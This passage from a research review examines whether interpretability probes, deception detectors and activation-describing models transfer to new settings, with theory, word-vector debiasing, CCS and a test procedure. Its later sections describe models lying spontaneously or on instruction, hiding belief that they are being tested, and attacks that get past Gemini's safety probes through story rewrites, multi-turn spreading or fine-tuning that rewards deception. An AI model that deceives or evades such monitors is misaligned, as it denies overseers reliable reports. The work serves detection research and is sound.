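For example, if the shape directions have a cosine of 0 in the inputs and 0.6 in the targets, then $\nu_x = 1$ and $\nu_y = 0.25$, and the cosine in the network ends at 0.33. If the targets are separate labels for shape and colour, $\nu_y$ is zero and the directions become exactly parallel, whatever their cosine in the inputs. A language model learns to predict the next word, which can depend on combinations of concepts, so we shouldn't expect all of its directions to become parallel.

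The result holds for a linear network with one hidden layer, whose output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer. The four groups must also be the same size, and the contributions of shape, colour and their interaction must be at right angles to one another.

The inputs matter less with more hidden layers. In the example, the cosine in the last hidden layer rises from 0.33 with one hidden layer to 0.55 with eight. Within a deep network, the cosine also rises from layer to layer if the targets are better aligned than the inputs. Similarly, the truth directions for plain and negated sentences in Llama models go from opposite in early layers to fairly close in later ones.

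During training, the cosine overshoots its final value and then falls back if the cosines of the inputs and the targets add up to more than zero. The overshoot is larger when the network starts with smaller weights. With very small starting weights, the directions stay almost parallel for so long that a researcher could easily mistake this stage for the final result. A test's result can therefore depend on when in training it is run, and further training can make a direction less general.

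Yang and colleagues tested these predictions on small image classifiers that break several of the theory's assumptions. As predicted, shape directions were more parallel in deeper networks and later layers, and their cosine similarity peaked at a lower value during training when the starting weights were larger.

### What nonlinear steps do

Real networks also apply a nonlinear function to many of their values. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Yang and colleagues prove that in very wide two-layer networks, applying ReLU or a smoother function called erf multiplies the cosine between the two shape directions by a factor between 0 and 1. If the cosine is positive, this never brings the directions closer to parallel and usually makes them less parallel.

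ReLU also changes what the network learns, so clean targets are no longer enough to make the directions parallel. In the case Yang and colleagues solve, the cosine between the directions reaches 1 only if it isn't negative in the inputs. If the interaction completely dominates the inputs, the shape directions for red and blue end up opposite, even though the labels treat both colours alike.

To test the weakening effect in large models, Yang and colleagues removed the nonlinear function from the block just before the activations they measured. In Gemma 4 E2B, they tested 18 language pairs, with 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre" for each. The offsets became more parallel for all 18. Probes transferred at least as well as before for 17, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point. In the image model DINOv3, shape directions became more parallel or stayed the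 same at every layer.

So the weakening occurs in real models, but it seems to be a minor cause of failed transfer. This experiment also doesn't test whether the law for inputs and targets applies to language models, because it changes the network only after training.

### Parallel directions and inference

Parallel directions could also help a model apply what it learns from one case to others. Zeng and Wang tested this with four made-up words per session, such as "baf". The model answers "left" or "right" to one word at a time and then sees the correct answer and its reward. Occasionally, all the correct answers swap without warning. A model that has only memorised an answer for each word must relearn each answer separately, while a model that represents the two sets of rules can change all its answers after one mistake.

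Some sessions showed this quick change and others didn't. Zeng and Wang measured how consistently the models' activations separated the two sets of rules across different words. The parallelism score was 0.50 in sessions with inference and 0.41 in the others. A classifier trained on two of the words was 85% accurate on words it hadn't seen in sessions with inference, compared with 75% in the others. The directions that separated the words from each other were about equally consistent in both kinds of session.

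Two directions with a score of 0.50 are far from parallel. In the gender example, that score corresponds to $c \approx 0.58$, so the interaction is more than half as large as the shared part. Model size may also explain some of the difference between sessions, because larger models made the inference more often and tended to have clearer representations of the rules.

Zeng and Wang then trained models on text from the task, which raised the share of sessions with inference from 16% to 76% and also made the directions more parallel. When they instead trained models only to make the directions parallel, without practice at predicting answers, the share rose to 43%. Applying this second method to the higher layers alone raised accuracy on the first new word after a mistake by 21 percentage points, compared with 17 for the middle layers and a nonsignificant 5 for the lower ones.

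The second intervention is better evidence than the correlation because it changed the geometry directly. However, it used labels for the rules in force, the correct answer and the reward, so some of the gain could come from teaching the model to distinguish these more clearly, whether or not the directions were parallel.

### What a probe can read from a random network

A probe can be accurate even if directions aren't parallel. With $c = 1$, the gender offsets for royal and common words are at right angles, but a probe trained on both can classify gender perfectly along $f$. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (October 2026) shows that a probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing.

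The paper's simulation turns two numbers that represent a position into 256 random waves, which then pass through a two-layer network. When the network had random weights and about 100 units per layer, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, about as well as from a trained network. A wide random network computes so many functions of its input that some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any smooth function. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network represents a factor in a simple way.

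The paper proposes three further tests:

- Reverse predictivity uses the factors to predict the activations, instead of the other way round. The score is low if most of the variation in the activations has no linear relation to the factors.
- Spectral concentration looks at the few directions in which the activations vary most, as many as there are factors, and measures how much of the variation along each is a linear function of the factors.
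- Transfer across conditions trains a probe in one setting and tests it in another, as CCGP does.

In the simulation with 1,024 units per layer, the factors explained about 20% of the variation in activations in the random network, 78% in a trained network, and 99% in a network whose training also penalised large weights. Probes read the position perfectly from both trained networks despite this difference. The random network did worse than the trained ones on the transfer test at small and moderate widths but nearly matched them at large widths. Successful transfer can therefore come from width alone, so a random network is a useful baseline for transfer tests.

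For DINOv3, the factors were the 12 position coordinates of people and animals in drawn scenes. Probes explained 88% of the variation in these positions, but the positions explained only 18% of the variation in the activations, compared with 2% for an untrained copy. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because 12 factors can explain at most as much variation as the 12 directions with the most variation. In one of the two drawing styles, the positions explained 35% of that maximum in DINOv3 and 5% in the untrained copy. In larger versions of DINOv3, the probes were more accurate, but the positions explained a smaller share of the variation in the activations.

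DINOv3 thus does much more than a random network, but the positions are far from being its main axes. Truth is probably far from being a main axis in a language model too, because the model has to represent many other things. A direction with little variation can still transfer, so a low score on reverse predictivity or spectral concentration isn't a reason to abandon a probe. For someone who wants to use the probe elsewhere, the transfer test matters most.

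### Predicting transfer

The table compares the main predictors of whether a direction or map will transfer. The results for cosines come from Azizian and colleagues' correctness probes and from two studies by Ying and colleagues, which also cover truth, gender and several other concepts. Braun and colleagues studied agreement among training differences, Rohweder and colleagues studied the neutral prompt, and Christ and colleagues studied applying one relation's map to another.

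| Predictor | What it predicts | Result | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine between two probes | How well one probe works on the other's data | Explains 1% to 72% of the variation | Labelled data from the target |
| Covariance-weighted cosine | The same | Explains at least 93% | Labelled data from the target |
| Agreement among training differences | How reliably a steering vector works on new inputs | More agreement goes with fewer reversed inputs | Training examples only |
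| Rank of the answer after a neutral prompt | How faithful a relation map is | Rank correlation of 0.74 in OLMo-3-7B, lower in most other models | The model's own answers |
| How often subjects and objects appear together | How reliably a relation map edits answers | Correlation of 0.82 | The training text and a list of correct pairs |
| Whether two relations have the same kind of answer | Whether one relation's map works on the other | Often works within a group, almost never between groups | A description of both relations |

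The covariance-weighted cosine is by far the most accurate, but Ying and colleagues found that it explained only 79% of the variation when the target's direction was a difference between two averages. Researchers compute most steering vectors and many truth directions this way, including many of the directions in earlier sections. The cosine also becomes less accurate when one class is much rarer than the other, as lies usually are.

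Both cosines also require labels from the target, and anyone who has those can test the old probe on them. A cosine can therefore help explain why a probe failed, but it can't be used to predict the failure. Ying and colleagues suggest finding the target's direction without labels, using a method such as CCS. But CCS can find a direction that tracks the word "not" instead of truth, and a comparison with that direction would be misleading.

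Most of the predictors that work without labels for a new setting or concept predict transfer to new cases of a behaviour or relation that researchers have already chosen. Only the kind of answer a relation calls for helps predict transfer between relations, and researchers can easily misjudge it from a description, as Christ and colleagues did with their relations about age.

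## What interpretability plans assume about transfer

Several proposals for making language models fairer or safer depend on transfer, because they apply something learned in cases where examples are easy to get to cases where good examples are scarce. How closely the two kinds of case must match depends on the use. Deleting a concept, for instance, requires a much closer match than detecting it.

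### Deleting gender from word vectors

Word vectors pick up stereotypes from text, so the offset from "she" to "he" also leads from "midwife" to "doctor". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) introduced hard debiasing, which estimates a gender direction from pairs such as she:he and removes the component along that direction from the vectors of words that should be neutral, such as occupations. For this to work, a direction estimated from words that are gendered by definition must also capture stereotypes about jobs, which are arguably a different concept.

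Raters then judged the analogies that the vectors produced. Before debiasing, midwife:doctor had a bias score of 10, and analogies about twenty places down the list still scored 7. After debiasing, the list started with hostess:bartender at 8, and scores fell to 2 about twenty places down.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested two debiasing methods and found that they mostly hid the bias. Researchers could still recover it from the distances between the supposedly neutral words. For example, "nurse" may end up no closer to "she" than to "he" but still be close to "receptionist" and far from "surgeon".

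The deleted direction has to match the direction of the stereotype closely. If the cosine between them is $a$, deletion leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1 - a^2}$ of the original gap between the classes. In the earlier example of red and blue shapes, deleting a direction with a cosine of 0.9 shrinks the gap from 3 to 1.3, and a new probe still has an AUROC of 0.82. Similarly, Ying and colleagues found that erasing truth in one domain left it readable in the others.

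A bias score measured along the deleted direction will fall to zero whatever remains elsewhere, so a fair test needs a newly trained classifier.

### Beliefs without labels, and hard questions from easy ones

People can label statements as true or false only if they know the answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this limit with contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method that Levinstein and Herrmann later tested on negations. The probe gives a probability $p^+$ that a statement is true and $p^-$ that its negation is true, and training minimises

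$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The two terms keep the probabilities adding up to 1 and away from one half. Across six models and ten question sets, the method was on average 4% more accurate than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged wrong answers.

But Levinstein and Herrmann's probe came close to minimising this formula by detecting the word "not", and a probe could also minimise it by detecting many other properties. Suppose a probe gives 1 to a statement and 0 to its negation if the statement mentions a person, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms are then zero, although the probe doesn't detect truth. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout also leaves the formula at its minimum.

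Burns and colleagues checked that their probes tracked truth by comparing the probes' outputs with known answers. CCS therefore trains without labels but still needs them for testing. To trust it on questions that nobody can answer, we have to assume that it transfers from questions that people can answer. That assumption would fail if the probe had learned common belief instead of truth, the risk that Levinstein and Herrmann described.

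Another plan is to train on easy questions, where labels are reliable, and apply the result to hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, using worked examples in the prompt, linear classifiers and light fine-tuning. Their models had up to 70 billion parameters, and their questions ranged from third-grade science to college level. For answering hard questions, training on easy ones often worked as well as training on hard ones. Easy data could even be the better choice, because hard data costs more to collect and contains more labelling errors.

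This seems to conflict with Poulis and colleagues' finding that a truth probe trained on counting among two cities transferred badly to five. Differences between the tasks may explain this. A model that has already learned college science may need only a few easy examples to learn what kind of answer to give, whereas the five-city statements probably require a different computation from the two-city ones.

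Both studies also needed hard questions with known answers. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) uses the same design, training on levels 1 to 3 of a set of competition mathematics problems and testing on levels 4 and 5. These experiments provide evidence of transfer to questions that people find harder, but they don't cover questions on which a model has a reason to mislead the person asking.

### Lie detectors on realistic lies

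A lie detector has to transfer at least to new settings. If the model represents different kinds of lies in very different ways, the detector also has to transfer to new concepts.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on a very simple contrast between an instruction describing the assistant as honest and one describing it as deceptive. After the instruction, they placed one of 306 true facts with its last five words cut off. The probes read only the activations for the truncated fact, which was identical in both versions. On new facts in Llama 3.1 8B, three of the five probes had an AUROC of 1.000.

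The best probe also scored 0.992 on AI Liar, a set of scenarios in which the instructions determine whether the same answer is honest or deceptive. On Roleplaying, where the honest and deceptive answers are worded differently, no probe scored above 0.706. AI Liar was constructed in the same way as the training data, so the high score there is closer to transfer to new cases of the same kind than to transfer across concepts.

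AUROC can also make a detector look more useful than it is. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a million honest responses would trigger 10,000 alarms, so developers may need a rate even lower than that. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread for lies and honest answers, the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate (the recall) is

$$\text{recall} = \Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) - 2.33\big)$$

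This gives about 75% for the red shape probe on red shapes, where its AUROC is 0.98, but only 6% for an AUROC of 0.706.

Real detectors can have lower recall than the formula predicts. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of a Gemini agent that used tools under pressure. The activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read the records. A probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979, for which the formula gives a recall of 71%. The measured recall was 56.8% at a false-alarm rate of 2% and 18.9% at 1%. A few honest turns with very high scores would produce this gap. The formula is only a rough guide here because the study measured false alarms on single turns and recall on whole records.

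Most lies in such tests come from models that researchers have told to deceive or placed in a role. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) compared instructed lies with spontaneous ones. In its scenarios, an assistant knows something awkward, such as a security breach, and a user asks a related question. The detector scored an instructed lie above the honest answer to the same question 90% to 100% of the time, but a spontaneous lie only 53% to 72% of the time. At the cut-off used, it flagged 9% of spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter one.

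This failure barely affected the overall AUROCs, 0.94 and 0.98, because only 9% and 4% of the lies were spontaneous. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take the failure as strong evidence that the detector is broken. Many of the spontaneous lies mislead by omission or euphemism, and some disclose the awkward fact almost as plainly as the honest answer does. The labels came from GPT-4o, which agreed with human labels on 86% of responses, so some of the missed lies may be mislabeled.

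A detector can even rank honest responses as more deceptive than lies when the kind of lie changes. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four sets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by open models. The table shows AUROCs for a logistic-regression probe on the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1. The last column shows results for a probe trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on. The comparison is only approximate because that probe read activations from a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive.

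| Lie | One fifth of the way through the layers | Two thirds of the way | Trained on the same kind of lie, two thirds of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the model itself, such as claiming to be human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

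In the last row, the probe almost always ranked the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie, and it caught at most 1% of the lies. This may be because the lie in this set resembles the refusal an honest assistant usually gives when someone asks about weapons. In the third row, the probe detected lies weakly at the earlier layer, and its ranking was reversed at the later layer.

### Probes in use at Google

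Developers already use probes to catch harmful requests, where the transfer problem is easier. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input, including prompts with close to a million tokens of code. Their work informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

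A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks in long prompts. A request that takes up 200 of 900,000 tokens has a weight of only about 0.02% in that average. When Kramár and colleagues used the highest value of a running average, a linear probe missed only 2% of the long attacks. So the probe's direction transferred to long prompts, and averaging over all tokens had hidden this. But the change also increased the false alarm rate on ordinary long prompts from 0.5% to 14%.

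The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. But it missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. They conclude that broad transfer requires both a suitable probe design and varied training data.

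### Models that describe activations in words

A more ambitious plan is to train a language model to answer any question about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of several models to do this. Each copy, or oracle, receives activations from the original model and a question in plain English in its prompt. The training questions covered the original model's instructions, simple properties of a text such as its sentiment, and the words just before or after the activations. An oracle is useful for auditing only if it transfers to kinds of questions it wasn't trained on.

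One test used 20 Gemma models that had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, models had learned facts about fictional people, and the prompt contained only a person's name. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with 5% without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. In both tests the information was in the model's weights and not in the prompt, so an oracle couldn't succeed just by reconstructing the prompt.

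These are real cases of transfer, but the oracles are often wrong, and their answers don't indicate uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reduced the problem on the secret-word task by sampling ten answers per question and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the questions with an answer.

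They also found a familiar problem with cut-offs. An oracle asked whether a model was flattering the user scored 50%, the same as guessing, and strongly tended to answer "No". The relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" still gave an AUROC of 0.83, so its output contained the information but needed a different threshold.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they know, and must rely on transfer for the rest. The paper's alternative doesn't need known answers. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both learn to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, and the reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

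The descriptions can reveal information that a model's output leaves out. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B was better at identifying attributes such as the native language of an essay's author from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. This was true for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question.

But a description can allow a good reconstruction and still contain false statements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that further training made descriptions more useful but also added more unsupported details. The score also gives little weight to concepts that account for little of the variation. If an intention to deceive accounted for 1% of the variation, omitting it from every description would lower the score by about one percentage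 point.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to detect when Claude believes it is being tested but doesn't say so. They couldn't check Claude's beliefs directly, so they checked whether the descriptions their method produced changed as expected. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for evaluations than for real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. This is good evidence that the method detects some of these beliefs, but it can't show how many the method misses.

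### When no trustworthy examples exist

This difficulty is worse for strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. They contrast an opossum that plays dead by instinct with a poker player who bluffs because of what an opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably acting on a trained reflex, more like the opossum than the poker player.

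Instructing a model to deceive creates other ambiguities. A model told to act as a dishonest salesman may be playing a part without intending to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true, and then an answer that looks false is sincere. Labelling deception from the model's written reasoning helps only when the model writes the deception down. A detector tested on such labels might recognise talk of deception but miss deception that the model doesn't write about.

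Without examples to train on, researchers have to build the detector entirely from examples of other concepts, such as false statements about cities or instructed lies. They also lack the examples they would need to test whether the transfer worked. Cyberattack probes don't have this problem, because security experts can write and label attacks.

If a detector misses a share $m$ of lies, the chance that it catches all of $n$ independent lies is $(1 - m)^n$. For a miss rate of 5%, this chance drops below 5% at $n = 59$. So a developer who wants to be reasonably confident that a detector misses fewer than one lie in twenty needs to test it on about 59 genuine lies and find no misses. Thousands of instructed lies can't replace them, since Hollinsworth and colleagues' detector caught nearly all the instructed lies but almost none of the spontaneous ones.

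Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently test transfer to strategic deception, and that a developer would need evidence from such a test before responding to an alarm with a costly step such as pausing a model's deployment. They don't claim that the transfer will fail.

### Larger models and broader data

Some researchers expect larger models and more varied training data to close these gaps. Model size may explain a large difference in the Roleplaying results. Bajwa and Poesio took their training method from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, whose probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 on Roleplaying with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. By the formula above, that corresponds to catching 59% of lies instead of 6% at a 1% false-alarm rate. But Bajwa and Poesio didn't run a larger model, and they cite a study of probes for high-stakes conversations in which AUROC rose only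 from 0.887 to 0.916 between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used lie detectors to decide which responses needed careful review during training. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of responses that were deceptive and undetected after training fell from 34% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for one with 405 billion. This was partly because larger models were already less deceptive before this stage. On spontaneous lies, a detector trained on the model's own responses scored 0.61 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.72 for a 70-billion-parameter one. A detector trained on text written by others scored about chance at both sizes (0.54 and 0.53).

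The evidence for training on broader data is stronger. Ying and colleagues' probe worked on every kind of truth and lie in its varied training data. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles trained on more varied data did better on most tests than oracles trained on the same number of less varied examples. Kramár and colleagues reduced the share of long attacks that one probe missed from 88% to 1.3% by adding long prompts to its training data, although this made training 22 times as expensive.

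In the first and last of these cases, the new data included the kind of example that the probe then had to handle. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The researchers chose the best probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit, but their tests on synthetic data suggest that it is achievable if the kind of deception is known in advance. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception they are worried about and use a probe for each. This is sensible for known threats, but it helps little with a kind of deception that nobody has labelled.

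### A test procedure

Researchers can still rule out many bad detectors before relying on one. The following steps apply to probes, steering vectors and models that describe activations.

1. Hold out whole concepts, and remove close relatives of them from the training data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does the first part by training probes on instructed deception and scoring them on three other kinds of lie. Only one of its four models had data for all three, so it is also worth checking that a comparison between models covers the same lies.

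2. Repeat the test with shuffled pairs or labels, as Fournier and colleagues did for word vectors, and with a classifier that sees only the text. If the text classifier does as well as the probe, the activations may add nothing.

3. Report each held-out concept separately, because averages can hide reversals. In the Mistral table, the first and last rows average 0.45 for the earlier layer.

4. Change the wording, the answer format, the length of the input and the layer. Choose the layer and the method of combining tokens before looking at results on the held-out concept, because picking the best layer afterwards uses labels that won't be available in practice.

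5. Set the cut-off on ordinary traffic from the place where the detector will run, and report recall at that cut-off. This step needs fewer labels than it seems to. If lies are rare, nearly all alarms on ordinary traffic are false, so the alarm rate is a good estimate of the false-alarm rate even when no one has found a single lie. With the detector trained on one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' datasets and used on another, catching 90% of lies in Qwen models meant flagging more than 30% of honest responses. Training on the right dataset kept this below 3% for all but the smallest models.

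6. Retest after any further training of the model. Some tools survive it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that description models still reconstructed activations nearly as well after light fine-tuning of the original model. Hollinsworth and colleagues also got the same rates of undetected deception whether their detector read the original model's activations or they retrained it on those of the fine-tuned model. But Cooney's lie detectors lost much of their accuracy on models trained to lie, so a detector that survives ordinary fine-tuning may still fail after training that rewards deception.
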